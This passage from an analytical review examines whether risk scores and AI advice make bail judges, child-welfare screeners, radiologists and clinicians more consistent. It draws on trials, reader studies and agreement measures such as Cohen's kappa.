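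This result and the apparently opposite one from the mid-Atlantic city come from different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge with Dane County's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the unaided judge set it in about 25 percent. An algorithm with a stricter cutoff will produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants as well as the judge does. Much of the problem in Dane County may therefore come from the county's table, which a county can change without changing the scores.

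The scores also seem to have been weak predictors. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results of the whole trial. Released defendants with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, the printout lowered the share receiving a signature bond from 58 to 45 percent. But across the trial, it had no detectable effect on missed court dates, new crimes, days in jail or racial fairness.

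The other likely reason, according to Danser and colleagues, is that bail itself makes little difference to behavior. They estimate that the kind of bail would change how only about 5 percent of arrested people behave. If that is right, even perfect advice could have prevented little misconduct.

The trial provides much less evidence about variation among judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe "the same human judge" deciding with and without the printout. The summary of the final results mentions several court commissioners, but it compares groups of cases, not commissioners. A trial with only one judge can't measure differences between judges or show whether a typical judge overrides well. If judges' skill varies as much in Dane County as it does in the mid-Atlantic city, the result could have depended on which judge took part.

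Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, examined 2,262 arrests from the first year and found that the types and amounts of bail varied less when the judge had the printout. They call the effect strong and statistically significant. The overall split between signature bonds and cash bail hardly changed in the 1,891 cases, so the reduction in variation may have been mostly in bail amounts or among defendants with similar scores.

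But this is variation from case to case, and much of it should exist because defendants differ. A judge who set bail at $500 for everyone would have no variation on this measure, but would treat a first-time shoplifter the same as someone with a long record of violence.

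## Did risk scores make child-welfare screeners more consistent?

Unlike bail research, child-welfare research includes a comparison of how much the same decision makers differed before and after they received a tool. Allegheny County hoped that its Family Screening Tool would make hotline screeners more consistent as well as more accurate, and it commissioned two Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) predicted that screeners would differ less, because a family gets the same score whichever screener takes the call, but they found no significant change.

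### Eleven screeners before and after

The evaluation covers only reports that screeners are free to dismiss. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate allegations of abuse, but screeners can dismiss reports of less direct risks, such as neglect or a parent's drug use. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the four months in between, when many families, especially those with newborns, got no score because of the county's rules for the new tool.

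The study measured consistency among the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 reports in each period. It estimated what share of all the children in the sample each one would have screened in, so that a screener who happened to take more worrying calls would not look stricter than she was. It did the same for two measures of accuracy. A screen-in counted as accurate if the investigation led to services or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. A screen-out counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days.

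The table gives the average across the 11 screeners and the spread among them, which is the standard deviation in percentage points.

| | Average before | Average after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children screened in | 49.4% | 51.2% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Accurate screen-ins | 42.5% | 46.9% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Accurate screen-outs | 85.0% | 82.4% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The spread in screen-in rates, which measures level noise, hardly changed. The spread in both measures of accuracy grew a little. None of the three changes is statistically significant. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's table shows that the variation in accurate screen-ins rose, although their text says it fell.

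They also tested each measure separately for four age groups and for Black and white children, for 21 tests in all. The only significant result was that screeners came to differ more in the accuracy of their screen-outs for children aged 7 to 12. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 tests.

The finding of no change is weak evidence that the tool failed to make screeners more consistent, because the evaluation could easily have found no significant change even if all 11 screeners had become equally strict. Its confidence intervals imply that identical screeners with these caseloads would still show a spread of about 2 points by chance. With so few screeners, the spread would have had to fall from 4 points to roughly 2 for the change to be statistically significant.

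Although the spread among screeners held steady, individual screeners' rates changed a lot. Screen-in rates rose for seven screeners and fell for four, with changes ranging from a 6-point fall to a 7-point rise. The published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between a screener's rate in the earlier period and her rate in the later one, so knowing who was strict in 2015 would hardly have helped predict who was strict in 2017. Chance accounts for perhaps a third of the variance in these changes. The rest suggests that screeners still differed almost as much as before, but that different people were now strict or lenient.

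The tool may not have caused this reshuffling, because the county changed several policies at the same time. Previously, screeners mainly gathered information for supervisors, who made the decision. Afterward, screeners also recommended a decision, though supervisors still made the final one. A screener's rate in the earlier period may therefore reflect her supervisors' strictness more than her own.

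The county also changed its rules on visiting a home before deciding whether to investigate. It had required a visit if any child in the household was under seven, and it lowered that age to four. It also began requiring visits for homeschooled children and for families with at least four reports in two years but no investigation. The software began to set screen-in as the default for the highest scores. Any of these changes could have increased or reduced consistency among screeners, regardless of what they thought of the score.

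### The screeners left out of the comparison

The 11 screeners handled about 61 percent of the children in the later period. Temporary staff, people who had left or recently joined, and anyone else who had taken too few calls in either period handled the rest. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that both groups had a raw screen-in rate of 48 percent before the tool. Afterward, the rate was 53 percent for the 11 screeners and 36 percent for everyone else.

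That 17-point gap is far larger than the spread among the regulars, and it did not exist before the tool. It may have little to do with how people used the score, since the figures do not adjust for differences in the cases and the group of other screeners changed between the two periods. But a family's chance of an investigation seems to have come to depend more on who answered the phone, and this would not show up in a study limited to the staff who stayed. Following the same people is the right way to test whether a tool changes their habits, but testing whether families get more equal treatment requires data on everyone who takes calls.

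The same researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, later evaluated a rebuilt version of the tool in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). They aimed to measure accuracy, children's later safety and racial disparities, but no longer consistency among screeners. Screen-in rates rose by about 2 percentage points compared with the period before any tool, almost entirely because of families that the new version labeled "high-risk protocol." This rise could have made screeners more consistent if the most lenient ones changed most, or less consistent if only the strict ones responded to the label.

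### Newcomers and veterans

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied everyone who answered the Allegheny hotline between December 2016 and December 2019. They divided the 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who worked there regularly before and after the tool arrived; 16 juniors, who started afterward; and 49 temporary staff. Seniors handled 41 percent of the 28,736 reports, juniors 34 percent and temporary staff 25 percent.

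Senior screeners screened in more families than juniors did at nearly every score, and juniors' decisions followed the score more closely. Each extra point on the 20-point scale raised the chance of a screen-in by 0.8 percentage points for a senior and 1.1 for a junior, after adjusting for the allegations, the family, the month and the supervisor. Between the lowest and highest scores, the increase adds up to about 15 percentage points for a senior and 21 for a junior.

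These estimates imply that juniors and seniors differed most over families with low scores. Juniors were about 10 percentage points less likely than seniors to screen in a family with a score of 1, but only about 4 points less likely to screen in a family with a score of 20. The difference is therefore partly pattern noise. Seniors were stricter in general and especially reluctant to screen out a family because its score was low.

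This might be because seniors had learned to judge calls without a score and kept doing so. But temporary staff followed the score no more closely than seniors did, and many of them had little experience of any kind. How regularly someone uses the tool may matter as much as whether they ever worked without it.

The groups may also have handled different kinds of cases. Supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave more complex reports to experienced screeners. The average score was almost the same for all three groups, at about 13, but the score doesn't reflect a caller's tone or background sounds. If supervisors sent seniors the low-scoring reports that sounded worrying, that would explain why seniors screened in more families and why their decisions followed the score less closely. The study has no good measure of which children were in danger, so it cannot show whether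 seniors or juniors made better decisions.

Staff turnover could change how much screeners differ even if no screener changes how she decides. Suppose every senior screener screens in 50 percent of families and every junior screener 44 percent. An office staffed entirely by seniors has no level noise. Once juniors replace half of them, the standard deviation of screen-in rates is 3 percentage points, and once juniors replace the rest, it returns to zero. A researcher who compared the all-senior office with the mixed one would conclude that screeners had become less consistent, while one who compared it with the all-junior office would find no change.

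Juniors also differ from one another. If they all rely on the score more than seniors do, they should differ less than seniors, and an office might become more consistent as its veterans leave. This is a guess, because Cheng and Chouldechova compare group averages, not the spread within each group. Juniors might also come to rely less on the score as they gain experience. And an office that becomes consistent through turnover loses people who know how to judge a call without a score, which is why Cheng and Chouldechova urge agencies to find ways to preserve that knowledge.

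### When the score was wrong

Allegheny screeners needed that kind of judgment earlier than expected, because until February 2019 a software fault caused the tool to treat some facts about families as zero when it calculated scores. As a result, many of the scores screeners saw were wrong, usually too low. Nobody had told the screeners about the fault, but they could look up the correct facts in the county's records.

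In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova first studied the fault by comparing the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have produced. According to Cheng and Chouldechova's summary, screeners followed the score less when it was wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova then retested this on 14,475 reports, adjusting for the allegations, the supervisor and other differences between cases.

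Suppose the screen shows a score of 10 for two families, which is correct for one but should have been 15 for the other. Screeners who relied on the score alone would treat the two families alike. Cheng and Chouldechova found that among families with the same displayed score, screeners were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in those whose score was too low than those whose score was correct. This difference is about the same as the effect of 11 extra points on the displayed score. The fault did not affect families at random, so some of the difference may come from other features of the affected families.

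Screeners were much less likely to correct for scores that were too high. They were only about 4 percentage points less likely to screen in these families than families for whom the same score was correct, and the difference was not significant among reports that were not screened in by default. An inflated score may be harder to notice, since a screener would have to realize that something in the family's history was missing. Screeners may also worry more about leaving a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation.

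The inflated scores probably led to some shared errors, which are mistakes that several decision makers make because they rely on the same algorithm. If every screener accepts a score of 16 for a family that should have had a 9, they may all decide to investigate, and their agreement would count as an improvement in consistency.

Juniors generally followed the score more closely than other screeners, but they responded just as strongly when it was too low. Among reports without the default, a score that was too low raised the chance of a screen-in by 14 percentage points for seniors and temporary staff and 15 for juniors. By contrast, only some bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city prevented misconduct with their overrides. If all screeners correct the same mistakes, their corrections add nothing to the differences among them. But these are group averages, and some screeners within each group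 may have been much better at correcting mistakes than others.

The fault also provides some evidence of how closely staff followed the default. Screeners and supervisors dismissed 37 percent of the 1,494 reports whose displayed scores were high enough to trigger it. Above the threshold, the exact score had no clear effect on the decision.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes at the time. A randomized trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county can, but it tested whether the tool protects children, not whether it makes workers' decisions more consistent. The trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), followed 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022.

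In this county, teams decide which families to investigate. Three or four teams meet each weekday morning. Each team has about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, drawn from a pool of about 170, and the mix changes from day to day. One person reads out the caller's report while others look up the family's records and take notes. The team then discusses the case until everyone agrees. Teams chose to investigate about 30 percent of reports.

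The tool estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 means 14 percent and a score of 20 means 48 percent. The estimate is based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not include the new allegation. The teams already had access to nearly all of this information, so the tool mainly summarized the family's history for them.

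For each family, a computer decided at random whether the tool would show a score. Workers entered the report's number either way, but saw no score for families in the control group. A family kept its assignment if it was reported again, so the trial compares families whose scores were always available with families whose scores never were. In an earlier trial in Douglas County, also in Colorado, teams could see scores only on some days, so a family reported twice might have had a score the second time but not the first. Teams were free to ignore the score, but according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

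Grimon and Mills matched the children to statewide hospital records, which are a better test than later reports to the agency because many incidents are never reported. They built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit that studies have associated with abuse or neglect. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 17 per 100 children to between 13 and 14.

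The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The fall in the index is barely significant by the usual standard, and the fall in injuries is not significant (*p* = 0.068). Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial but not the method of combining them, although several other methods gave similar results. All six kinds became less common when scores were available. The trial found no clear effect on later reports or on removals from home, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

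Teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the tool, so the improvement did not come from more investigations. At every score, including high ones, the chance of an investigation was nearly the same whether or not the team could see the score.

An earlier draft of the study reported that, with the tool, teams became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills now explain this as a statistical accident. The draft included 544 children whose reports went to overflow teams, which did not use the tool, according to notes from their meetings. Without these children, the pattern disappears. Removing them is reasonable if a report's chance of reaching an overflow team did not depend on whether its score was available.

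Teams had good reasons not to follow the score. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. It rules out an investigation if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the score is high. Child-protection workers had also already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little.

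The tool seems to have helped teams decide which families to investigate, even though they did not follow its recommendations. When scores were available, the children whom teams screened out later suffered somewhat less harm, which suggests that teams had become better at recognizing who was safe. The share of investigators' visits that found an injury also rose from 6 to 11 percent. Investigators did not see the score, so this increase probably reflects better choices by the teams.

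When scores were available, workers' notes more often included siblings, custody arrangements and words such as "new," "prior" and "immediate" that relate the current report to the family's past. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those in which workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history freed the team to think about what was different this time. The notes vary a lot in quality and the changes in wording were small, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

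The trial is less informative about consistency because it compares families with and without scores, not teams with one another. A tool may also have less variation to remove when teams make the decisions. If five people judge a case independently, the average of their judgments varies less than half as much as one person's. Team members influence one another, so the real reduction is probably smaller, and a forceful supervisor could undo much of it. Still, a decision that five people must agree on probably depends less on any one person than a single screener's decision does.

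It would be very hard to tell from the trial's data whether teams differed less when they had scores. The comparison is possible in principle, because the same teams handled both groups of families. But the trial included only about two reports for each team meeting, and the members kept changing, so a strict team could look the same as one that happened to get two serious cases.

### Ignoring the middle of the scale

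Douglas County videotaped 52 team meetings for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), soon after it introduced its own risk-scoring tool. The study uses transcripts of 41 of those meetings, covering 207 reports, which capture what team members said and not only what they chose to write in their notes. The county had given only some teams access to the scores.

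Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. This makes some sense, because a middling score gives a team little reason to change its mind. In Douglas County, a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of entering foster care within two years, compared with 35 percent for a child with a score of 20.

When a score conflicted with the team's own view, caseworkers usually discounted the score, saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to old records or particular risk factors, or that it did not account for context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which caseworkers changed their decision because of a high score, and no sign that caseworkers objected to the tool on principle.

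Some of these explanations were probably right, since the tool did rely heavily on history. But an explanation that a team can use whenever it disagrees with the score also hides the team's mistakes. If a team accepts a score of 19 when the report already sounds alarming and blames old records when the report doesn't, it will rarely learn anything from the tool.

This habit limits how much a score can reduce disagreement, because screeners probably disagree most about cases in the middle. Suppose two teams review the same 100 reports, 40 with extreme scores and 60 with middling ones. Without the tool, they would disagree on 2 of the extreme cases and 20 of the middling ones. If both teams follow extreme scores and ignore the others, the tool can eliminate at most 2 of their 22 disagreements. The real proportion depends on how well middling scores identify difficult cases. They may not do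 so very well, because the score leaves out the allegation the team is discussing.

The transcripts come from the first months of a new tool, when caseworkers were getting used to it and knew they were being filmed. They might have come to rely on the score more, or less, over time. But the wider trial in Douglas County supports the same conclusion. Grimon and Mills report that it slightly shortened discussions and changed investigation rates somewhat, but that the pandemic left too few cases to measure effects on children.

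### Who reduced the racial gap?

Researchers disagree about whether workers or the algorithm made the treatment of Black and white families more equal. Cheng and colleagues (2022), drawing on interviews with caseworkers, credit the workers with reducing racial disparities that the algorithm would have produced, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the algorithm with reducing disparities in the agency's decisions.

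Both can be right because they compare the same decisions with different alternatives. Suppose that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it investigates Black families at a rate 12 percentage points higher than white families. The gap would be 18 points if the algorithm decided alone, and it is 8 points when workers decide with the algorithm's help. The workers have then reduced the gap by 10 points compared with the algorithm alone, and the algorithm has reduced it by 4 points compared with the workers alone.

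Each comparison has a weakness. A researcher must choose a cutoff to estimate what the algorithm would have done alone, and the size of the gap depends on that choice. Grimon and Mills describe the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues as similar to a before-and-after comparison, so the gap might have changed even without the algorithm.

In the 2019 Allegheny evaluation, the gap between screen-in rates for Black and white children was smaller after the tool was introduced, but the tool may not be the reason. Before the tool, screeners screened in 53.1 percent of Black children and 43.7 percent of white children, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. Afterward, the rates were 50.3 and 42.9 percent, a gap of 7.4 points. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also estimated the monthly trends. In the 19 months before the tool, the rate for Black children had been falling by about 0.7 points a month and the rate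 for white children by about 0.2. After the tool was introduced, both rates were flat. The gap may therefore have been closing already and then stopped. Nobody knows whether it would have kept closing without the tool, but comparing only the averages may attribute to the tool a change that began before it.

In their 2023 evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that racial differences in immediate decisions generally narrowed under the rebuilt tool but did not disappear. Results for the following six months were mixed. The comparison covers more than three years, including the start of the pandemic, and they caution that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policies that came with it.

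The Colorado trial avoids the problem of trends, and its results support both sides. Without scores, teams were nearly twice as likely to investigate Black children as other children, even when the hidden scores were the same. With scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, so using the scores seems to have corrected the workers' decisions. But Grimon and Mills estimated that relying on the score alone would probably have led to disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children, which the workers avoided. The result for Black children is fragile because the trial included only 170 of them, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

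Whether researchers find a racial gap in screening depends partly on which families they treat as similar. After Allegheny County fixed the software fault, screeners were 5.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than a report about white children with the same score. When Cheng and Chouldechova also adjusted for the allegations and other details of the report, the supervisor and the month, the difference fell to 0.7 points and was no longer significant. Screeners may therefore have been responding to the content of the reports rather than to race. But if callers are quicker to report Black families, or describe the same conduct in harsher terms when the family is Black, adjusting for what callers say hides a real disparity.

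The average gap between Black and white children also cannot show whether a Black family's treatment depends on which screener takes the call. Among the 11 regular screeners in Allegheny County, the spread in screen-in rates for Black children fell from 5.9 percentage points to 3.3 after the tool arrived, which is about what chance alone would produce. For white children, it fell from 5.9 to 4.7. This is the best hint in the Allegheny data that the tool made screeners more consistent, but neither fall is statistically significant.

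## Does AI advice make clinicians agree more?

Researchers can test consistency more directly in medicine than in bail or child welfare, because many clinicians can judge the same case. In a typical reader study, several radiologists read the same scans with and without an AI, often a few weeks apart so that they forget their first answers.

Zhao, Packer and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 such studies. With AI, readers caught 79 percent of cancers, up from 67 percent, and correctly cleared 87 percent of scans without cancer, up from 82 percent. But the studies typically had only five or six readers, and the review raised concerns about bias in half of them. On average, about half the patients in these studies had cancer, far more than in a screening clinic, so readers may have taken an AI's warnings more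 seriously than they would at work. The review also covers accuracy rather than agreement, and readers can become more accurate on average without agreeing more.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans and each calls 20 of them suspicious. They both flag 12 and both clear 72, so they agree on 84 percent. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If each had flagged 20 scans at random, they would still have agreed on 68 percent, mostly because they would both clear most scans. The Harris County magistrates would also often agree by chance, because nearly all of them refuse most personal bonds.

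Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement that two readers achieve beyond chance, as a share of the most they could achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means readers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. By convention, researchers call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more readers, and weighted versions penalize small disagreements less than large ones.

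Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the two radiologists had each flagged half the scans and still agreed on 84 percent, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.68. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Comparing the same readers on the same scans, with and without AI, is safer.

### Mammograms and fractures

Ahmadzade and colleagues had 14 radiologists read mammograms from 65 women with and without AI. Among general radiologists, kappa for breast density rose from 0.50 to 0.81. Breast specialists improved less, probably because they were already more accurate, so the two groups became more alike. The radiologists also became more consistent with themselves, which means less occasion noise.

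These kappas measure how well radiologists agreed with a gold standard, not with one another. Radiologists who all move toward the same answers will usually agree with one another more, but the kappas don't show how much more. Two radiologists who each match the standard on 90 percent of scans could agree with each other on anywhere from 80 to 100 percent. Breast density may also be unusually easy to make more consistent, because radiologists rate it by dividing a continuous scale into four categories, and a shared tool can give them the same cutoffs.

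In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022), 12 radiologists read 314 mammograms in two sessions four weeks apart. They rated each breast on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Agreement between readers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.55 without AI to 0.63 with it. Accuracy also rose, from 0.74 to 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

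*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports a larger increase in agreement. It tested a tool on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle, and agreement between radiologists about each examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74. In 86 instances, at least five of the radiologists contradicted the AI. They were correct in 76 of these, usually because the AI had missed a fracture. Always following the AI would have made the radiologists agree perfectly, but they would have been wrong in those 76 instances.

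### Sleep scorers and two standards

Whether AI advice makes clinicians agree more can depend on who defines a correct reading. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who mark arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea. Scorers often disagree about arousals, and in this study their unaided marks agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

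The scorers first marked two patients' recordings alone, then revised their marks after seeing the AI's suggestions. Kraft and colleagues graded the results with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false arousals. They used two answer keys: the marks from the clinic whose records were used to train the AI, and a consensus of those marks and the ones the eight scorers had made without AI.

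| | Clinic's marks: alone | Clinic's marks: with AI | Consensus: alone | Consensus: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 score | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Spread among scorers (standard deviation) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Measured against the clinic's marks, the scorers became more accurate and more alike. Measured against the consensus, their average accuracy did not change, and the spread, calculated here from the individual scores, fell only slightly. The scorers seem to have learned one clinic's habits from the AI. That would be useful to a company that wants all its staff to score the same way, but it doesn't mean the scorers found more of the true arousals. The comparison with the consensus may slightly understate the AI's benefit, because the consensus includes the scorers' own unaided marks.

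The spread measured against the clinic's marks fell partly because some of the scorers furthest from those marks moved the most. The scorer with the lowest unaided score, 0.29, closed 78 percent of the distance to the AI's score, while one who started at 0.55 closed only about 13 percent. This is the favorable case in the earlier example of three judges, where the judge who differs most from the tool also defers to it most.

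The results for arousal counts were less favorable. Seven of the eight scorers moved closer together, from between 48 and 124 arousals alone to between 112 and 162 with AI. The eighth, who had already marked far more than anyone else, went from 212 to 311 after accepting most of the AI's suggestions, so the gap between the highest and lowest counts grew from 164 to 199. Scorers added many marks after seeing the AI's suggestions but seldom deleted their own, so the advice could do little to lower the count of someone who was marking too much.

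With only eight scorers and two recordings, one unusual scorer can change the study's result. But an unusual scorer also matters in a clinic with eight scorers, because a patient's diagnosis may depend on whether that person reads the recording.

### When agreement barely moves

In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read MRI scans from 100 patients. They read each patient's scans alone and then immediately again with a commercial AI. Agreement among the radiologists, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. Accuracy didn't change significantly either.

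The simplest reason is that the readers rarely changed their scores. The two residents changed 19 of their 200 scores, the two radiologists with intermediate experience changed 9, and the two experts changed 7. Changing 35 scores out of 600 can't increase agreement much. A radiologist who has just committed to an answer may also be reluctant to revise it a minute later.

The few changes readers made did not appear to be improvements. Of the 15 cases in which they lowered a suspicious score, 5 turned out to be significant cancers, compared with 1 of the 8 in which they raised a low score. These numbers are small, but if the changes were improvements, cancer should have been more common among the cases readers upgraded.

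The radiologists disagreed most about scans in the middle of the five-point scale. Kappa for the middle score was 0.19 without AI and 0.13 with it, compared with more than 0.7 for the highest score. The advice therefore helped least with the scans where a patient's result depended most on which radiologist read them. Similarly, the child-welfare teams in Douglas County mostly disregarded middling risk scores.

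An earlier study of the same software, by Winkel and colleagues, reached a different conclusion. Ponsiglione and colleagues report that agreement in that study about which scans were clearly suspicious rose from 0.22 to 0.36. Its readers had a break between sessions, so they could not stand by an answer they had just given. They also used an older version of the scoring rules and started from much lower agreement, which left more room for improvement.

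A mammography study in Singapore falls in between. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior residents, from 0.59 to 0.62 among senior residents and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants. None of these increases is statistically significant on its own, but a small effect is plausible because kappa rose in all three groups.

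Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial tools on chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Five radiologists read the images once alone and once with each tool, with two weeks between sessions. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, no tool consistently made them more accurate. Accuracy fell for some pairings of radiologist and tool because the radiologist reported more abnormalities that weren't there. Three of the five radiologists became faster, and four became more confident.

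The Munich study reports no measure of agreement, but it shows that the same tool had different effects on different radiologists. Hospitals also buy different tools, so even if a tool makes radiologists within one hospital agree more, radiologists at hospitals with different tools could still come to agree less with each other.

### Do weaker readers gain the most?

If AI helps the least accurate clinicians most, differences in accuracy should shrink. The main earlier evidence on this comes from Pranav Rajpurkar's medical AI team at Harvard Medical School. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes the team's experiment with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave the predictions too little weight.

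Individual results varied widely around that average. In a 2024 analysis of 140 radiologists, the team measured the gap between each radiologist's estimate of the probability that a patient had a given condition and the correct probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The radiologists judged 324 cases between them for 15 kinds of finding, such as a collapsed lung or a fracture. Without AI, their average error ranged from 6 to 14 points. With AI, average error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist who improved most and rose by 1.3 points for the one who worsened most.

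Some of that range is due to measurement error. After correcting for this, the half of radiologists who benefited more improved by about 0.5 points, while the other half got worse by about 0.4. Years of experience, chest specialization and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not reliably gain more from it either. When the team measured unaided skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the link between low skill and improvement was not statistically significant. Using the same cases for both measurements produced a strong link, but that analysis is faulty because anyone who happened to read badly without AI will seem to have improved with it, just as a judge who happened to hear difficult cases seems to become less strict.

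AI that helps some radiologists and harms others, regardless of skill, tends to widen the differences in their accuracy. Suppose half of a department's radiologists have an average error of 8 points and half have 12, so the standard deviation is 2. If AI lowers the error by 1 point for half of each group and raises it by 1 for the rest, the errors become 7, 9, 11 and 13, and the standard deviation rises to 2.2. The department's average error is unchanged, but a patient's result depends slightly more on who reads the scan.

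The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more than anything the team knew about the radiologist. When the AI was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80, which was rare, their errors rose by about 17 points.

Several later studies did find that less experienced readers gained more from AI. In *AI improves MRI diagnosis of prostate cancer*, Morton reports that 61 readers from 17 countries reviewed 360 prostate scans with and without AI. With AI, the share of cancers caught rose by 3.7 percentage points for non-experts and 1.5 points for experts. Non-experts also improved slightly more at clearing patients without cancer.

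Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports similar evidence from routine screening, where 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists used an AI system. The generalists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before using the system and 4.99 with it. The specialists did not improve significantly, and their rate with AI, 4.76, was statistically similar to the generalists'. With the system, a woman's chance of having a cancer found may therefore have depended less on which type of radiologist read her mammogram.

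A second human reader, rather than the AI's advice, may account for some of the extra cancers found. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had flagged as suspicious, the system could send it to a breast specialist for another look. The lead author works for the company that makes the system, and the study could not measure how many cancers radiologists missed. It also compares groups, so the 60 generalists might still have differed from one another as much as before.

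The later results don't necessarily contradict the analysis of 140 radiologists. A tool may help generalists more than specialists on average and still harm some generalists. The tasks also differed. The 140 radiologists saw only probabilities for 15 findings, whereas many cancer tools mark the suspicious spot, which probably helps more when a reader would otherwise have missed it. On current evidence, AI can narrow the gap between experts and non-experts on some tasks, but a hospital cannot tell from a radiologist's experience whether AI will help that radiologist.

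### Asking a language model

Doctors can also describe a patient to a large language model, a system trained on text that can suggest and explain diagnoses. Trials of this advice have mainly measured whether it makes doctors more accurate on average. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians who could use a language model and 74 percent for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so many of those with access must have ignored its advice or failed to ask for what they needed.

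Current models are much stronger, and a more recent trial showed a larger benefit. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65 percent of consultations without AI and 75 percent with it. The trial's reported kappa of 0.90 measures agreement among the three experts who graded the diagnoses, not among the physicians who made them.

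An average gain like this could come from every doctor improving a little or from a few improving a lot. If the doctors who were already best improved the most with the model, performance would vary more among doctors.

A risk score gives screeners a useful common reference point because any two who look up the same family see the same score, but two doctors who ask a language model about the same patient may get different answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites studies in which models answered identical questions inconsistently and became more or less accurate when the same clinical facts were reordered. Newer models may be more consistent, but doctors will still describe the same patient in different words and leave out different details.

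The model's answer may also depend on what the clinician already thinks. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of different ways for clinicians and a model to work together. Amoei and colleagues later analyzed 58 cases from that trial. The model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 percent of cases when the model answered after the clinician, but in only 3 percent when it answered first.

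Suppose one doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and a colleague suspects pneumonia in the same patient. If each tells the model their suspicion and its answer includes it, both will feel more confident but disagree as much as before. A fixed risk score might be wrong, but it could not support both diagnoses.

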